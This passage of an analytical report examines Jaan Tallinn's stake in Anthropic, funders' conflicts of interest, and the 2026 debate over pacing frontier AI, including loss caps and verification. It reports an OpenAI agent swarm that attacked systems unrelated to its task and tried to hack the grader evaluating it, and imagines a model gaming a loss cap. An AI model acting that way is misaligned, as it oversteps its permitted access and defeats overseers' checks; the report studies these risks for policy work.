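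The critic was asking about a joint refusal to invest, so this answers less of the criticism than it seems to. Tallinn had already called the criticism fair if one judges a policy by what happens when everyone in a similar position follows it. The participant who had declined to invest doubted that this kind of reasoning works for humans, who differ too much for one person's choice to determine another's. But Tallinn and Moskovitz were in the same funding round and could have talked to each other about refusing.

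The critic also warned that investing would make it socially harder to speak out about Anthropic later, and suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before buying its shares. Tallinn agreed with the warning but did not commit to the suggestion, saying only that, outside AI, he could hardly remember a start-up he had feared would do more harm than good.

Owning shares has not stopped Tallinn from speaking out. In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was handling dangerous things and that "I'm not sure if anyone should be." He called for a halt to training less than three weeks after the listing. Moskovitz has also worried on social media that Anthropic and AI are moving too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). But in 2023 Tallinn refused to comment on the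 leaked Anthropic fundraising document, and a call for every lab to stop strains his relations with Anthropic less than criticism of that company alone would.

It is unclear whether a halt would help or hurt his investments. It would hurt a company whose share price depends on future models, but with existing models still in use, it would also stop anyone from overtaking today's leaders. The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules for this reason, as Dina reported. The main risk of bias is that he might go easier on Anthropic than on its rivals. He has called it the most safety-conscious lab he has seen, which may well be true, but as a shareholder he would have reason to say so even if it were not.

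Moskovitz has the same conflict of interest as Tallinn, since both were among Anthropic's first investors. Together they provided almost all the money in SFF's main 2026 round, so groups that test AI models or lobby for rules on AI companies depend on people with a large stake in one of those companies. The S-process gives only partial protection, because the funders still decide how much to trust each evaluator. Their grants don't suggest that they are shielding Anthropic, since both funded PauseAI Global, which wants Anthropic and every other developer to stop their training runs.

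### Did his money change what Anthropic became?

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The round Tallinn led supplied less than 0.1 per cent of that. Larger sums soon followed from the crypto exchange FTX, which invested $500 million about a year after the first round, and from Google, which had invested $300 million by April 2023.

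Early money can matter more than its share of the total, because it can determine whether a company starts on time and who joins it. The best evidence on whether Tallinn's money mattered would be the other offers the founders had in 2021 and the reasons the first employees gave for joining. Tallinn knows the founders and his view is well informed, but he has an obvious interest in believing that his money made no difference. Even his critic came to agree with him about the funding, but the effect on recruitment is still an open question.

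There is little sign that he has gained influence. He told Hsu that he was not directly involved in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos, its top model at the time. He said that each stakeholder has had "less and less voice" as the board has grown, and that events move too fast to follow from out of town. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. Amazon and Google, which own shares worth about $316 billion between them, supplied the kind of money that Tallinn had hoped to displace.

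The Mythos delay encouraged Tallinn, who called it the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, so the delay is better evidence of the founders' views than of their investors' influence. If Tallinn's money did help, it most likely did so by letting them start without a shareholder pressing for profit.

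Even with that freedom, the founders have ended up with a plan that Tallinn opposes. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing for the listing, the core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, and it will not slow down on its own. Tallinn says the use of AI to build better AI has to stop. In 2023, when he said "Plan A failed", he complained of a "dissonance" between private concern and public resistance to acting on it, and the filing suggests that he was right.

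His two defences also weaken each other. If Anthropic could have replaced him with any other investor, he could not expect much influence over it. But if his name mattered to the founders and their first recruits, he helped create another competitor by investing.

### Have the returns paid for enough?

So far, Tallinn's investment in Anthropic seems to have paid for little of his giving. When a commenter asked in 2025 what limited his grants, he cited illiquidity and crypto prices, and his contribution to SFF's main round hardly changed in 2026. He presumably profited earlier from the sale of DeepMind, and that money may have paid for some of his grants. But if Anthropic sped up AI development, it did so years ago, and most of the safety money that is supposed to make up for it has yet to arrive.

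Tallinn told Hsu that the world spends at most $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on building AI infrastructure. If he owns even a tenth of 1 per cent of Anthropic, selling that stake could raise $1.1 billion, enough to match a year of that safety spending. If he divided the proceeds as he divided his money in SFF's 2026 round, about $220 million would go to work that bears on a slowdown, by the wider count, and $34 million to groups that campaign for a pause.

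Other Anthropic shareholders may be giving at the same time as Tallinn. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the seven founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. The pledged shares were worth about $114 billion at the price the day after the listing. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would exceed Tallinn's estimate of the whole field's annual spending. This weakens his hedge, because the founders can give more when his shares rise, and each extra dollar from him then does less good. The exception is work that the founders are unlikely to fund, such as a campaign to stop their own training runs. His money would be hard to replace there, but little of it has gone to such campaigns so far.

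## Should funders pay for a slowdown?

A grant for a slowdown is worth making only if slower AI progress would make people safer and the money would make a slowdown more likely. Both conditions have looked different since the heads of the largest AI companies began asking for limits in 2026.

### The calls of 2026

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems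 unrelated to its task, then tried to hack the grader evaluating it. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

The US government left the matter largely to the companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalised self-regulation, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their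 tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Amodei then asked for a law, and his main new proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself.

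### The case for paying

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent getting models to behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. His own proposals would gain much less time, according to Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who modelled them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Even if a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

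That gap is the best argument for outside money. A company can afford a short wait, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced one. But a company has much less reason to pay for a campaign that would make the wait ten times longer. Few donors will pay for one either, and pause campaigns received only a very small share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

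Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement to slow down. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China.

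The two men disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he sees no way to make the risk very small without an international agreement.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI distinguish an off-switch from a halt, which campaigners often treat as the same thing. An off-switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work on demand. A halt is the decision to use it, followed by a global moratorium until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. Someone who doubts that a halt is needed can still want the off-switch. Barnett and Scher also compare their preferred course with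 three others.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the table, "lock-in" means that harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent. The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who already favoured a halt, and they assume the halt works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. Still, the table shows why a funder might pay early, because an off-switch needs equipment, laws and inspectors that nobody could produce in the week after a disaster.

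Tallinn has funded both the AI Futures Project and MIRI, so their agreement with him is not independent support for his view. But MIRI, at least, did not adopt the view because of his money, since its founder persuaded him of it in the first place.

### Objections and replies

Trump objects to a slowdown because of China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", which suggests it is not eager to join one. But it was replying to an essay in which Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger, and it might respond better to an offer to stop together. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

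The harm a pause could do depends on its length. Suppose the United States leads China by nine months and pauses for three months to negotiate. If China carries on at full speed and the talks fail, the United States has lost a third of its lead and learned that no agreement is available. That may be a reasonable sacrifice for a serious attempt. A five-year pause while China carried on at full speed would be a disaster for anyone who fears a Chinese lead, so Lifland makes the rest of his plan depend on the talks.

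Limits could also protect the companies that ask for them. Perhaps these companies just want rules to "block new competitors", as Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) put it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei wanted to regulate the speed of a race his own company, Anthropic, was winning. Karpf called the race itself "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but he objected to letting the industry police itself. His objection is a reason to pay independent people to work on the rules, though donors who own shares in Anthropic are awkwardly placed to do so.

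Sacks said AI companies need no permission from Washington to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic has shown that he is partly right. But a company that slows down alone can lose its lead, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

A more technical worry is overhang, the build-up of unused computing power or ideas during a pause. When the pause ends, developers use what has built up and progress jumps. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept that nearly every way of slowing AI has this effect, but argue that it makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good.

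Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI normally gains one unit of capability a month. After a six-month pause, it gains two units a month until it catches up.

| Months from now | Capability without a pause | Capability with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

If level 8 is the dangerous one, the pause delays it from month 8 to month 10, but afterwards society has half as long to adjust to each new level. That is probably a good trade if people spend the first six months building defences and learning to monitor models, but it may not be if they mostly wait. A pause that governments lift gradually avoids much of the problem.

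Some people would also die because of a delay. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. As a rough calculation, if the benefits of advanced AI would last 100 years, a year's delay loses about 1 per cent of them, so it is worth accepting if it cuts the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. By that arithmetic, anyone who shares Tallinn's estimate of the risk should accept a good deal of delay. This doesn't help the people who would die during that year, and it gives little support to a pause that doesn't reduce the risk. Tallinn's version of a pause, which leaves existing models in use, would at least keep the benefits already available.

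Campaigns might turn politicians against the whole subject. Trump has blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, and Basu called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". But these attacks followed warnings from company executives as well as campaigners, so they don't show that donor-funded campaigns caused the hostility. The danger is greatest if a slowdown becomes identified with one American party, because a law or treaty would probably need support from both.

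Finally, the money might do more good in technical research. Amodei's view of current models makes this more plausible than it was in 2023. He thinks a pause "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". However, AI companies already spend a lot on that research, and they are unlikely to pay for outside pressure to stop their own training. The two kinds of grant also help each other, since a pause would give researchers time they need, and that time would be wasted without research. A funder therefore only has to judge where money is scarcer, not which kind of grant is better overall.

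### What should a limit cap?

In 2023 Tallinn favored limiting compute, an approach that has held up poorly. Dina reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, so a cap at that level would not have covered them. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who thought these gains were a very large part of the recent acceleration.

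OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the result instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed tracking pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

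loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not to cross each one until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal and says its units are a problem because Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does.

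Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and another splits it into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and only the second model appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Measuring loss per word on a shared set of texts would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build such a set fairly easily.

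Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it complies with any limit on loss. An auditor would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, people would have to read a company's training code and data.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published the company's loss curve, but his main example shows that a cap would miss large gains in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet Anthropic scored their overall ability at 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 reached 149,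 also with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Some evidence supports Kaplan's fear that a cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap on loss as a start, although they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If they are right, a cap on loss could fail to prevent what Tallinn fears most even if every company obeyed it. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. That would address Tallinn's worry more directly, but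 inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

### How far has verification come?

Someone has to check compliance with any of these limits, and that work can already start inside a willing company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access much like that of employees, and Amodei sees this as the key to checking any promise to slow down. Evaluators could read training code, look for tricks with the loss, and check whether the company is really observing a waiting period. But they need the company's consent unless a law requires it to let them in.

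Checking that a rival country is complying is much harder. In 2025 Barnett and Scher still listed as open questions which computers to monitor during a halt and how to make sure that known ones were not being used to break it. In August 2026 Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* described only "a small group of engineers" working on the technology. Amodo Design, one of Tallinn's grantees, appears to be among them, as the article's lead photograph carries its name. Frontier training still needs many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, so verification may have to be ready before better algorithms reduce the number needed.

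### Did donors help to cause the shift?

Amodei says he changed course because of faster progress and the OpenAI incident. He doesn't credit advocacy campaigns, and he mentions the 2023 letter only to say that its timing was wrong. TechRadar links the September calls to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that everyone could soon die. The simplest reading is that the companies were responding to events and that campaigners had little influence on them.

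Donors can claim more credit for the response to the incident than for the alarm about it. Amodei relied on an investigation by METR for his account of the incident, and he named METR as the sort of group that should provide embedded evaluators. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that SFF's donors funded in 2023. The AI Futures Project replied to Amodei's November proposals the day after he published them, estimating how much time the proposals would gain. Early funding is supposed to ensure that somebody has already worked on the options when companies and governments start looking for them. These examples support funding evaluators and policy researchers more than funding protest.

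No published evaluation seems to separate the effect of the grants from the effect of events. Opinion polls wouldn't settle the question, because people who see both a campaign and a frightening incident may not know which one changed their minds. Interviews with the officials and executives who made the decisions would be more informative, especially if they could say whose proposals they had read and what they would have done without them. A funder could pay for those interviews now, while memories are fresh.

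### When a grant might do harm

Most charitable grants risk achieving nothing. A grant for a slowdown may also have sign uncertainty, meaning nobody knows whether it does more good than harm. A successful campaign could produce a treaty, or it could allow a less careful developer to take the lead.

**An illustration with invented numbers.** A grant does good worth 10 with probability p and otherwise does harm worth 5. A safe alternative does good worth 2. The grant's expected value is

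10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5.

The grant beats the alternative when 15p − 5 is greater than 2, so p must be greater than 7/15, or about 47 per cent. It beats keeping the money when p is greater than one third. A funder who puts p at 40 per cent should therefore prefer the grant to doing nothing, but prefer the alternative to both.

The threshold depends on the assumed values. If the possible harm were only 1, as might be true of research into verification, the grant would beat the alternative once p exceeded 3/11, or about 27 per cent. The safe alternative may also carry risk. Tallinn thinks most technical safety research soon helps someone build stronger models. If that cuts the alternative's expected value from 2 to 0.5, the original grant needs a p of only about 37 per cent.

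Learning more can be very valuable when a funder doesn't know whether a grant would do good or harm. At a p of 50 per cent, the grant has an expected value of 2.5. A funder who could find out in advance would make the grant if it would do good, gaining 10, and otherwise choose the alternative, gaining 2. The average is 6, so the knowledge is worth up to 3.5, more than the grant itself. No study could provide that certainty, but a funder can start with work that is useful whether or not a pause turns out to be wise, such as verification and talks with Chinese scientists. It can then use what it learns to decide how much to spend on campaigns. Learning takes time, though, and Tallinn thinks only a few years are left.
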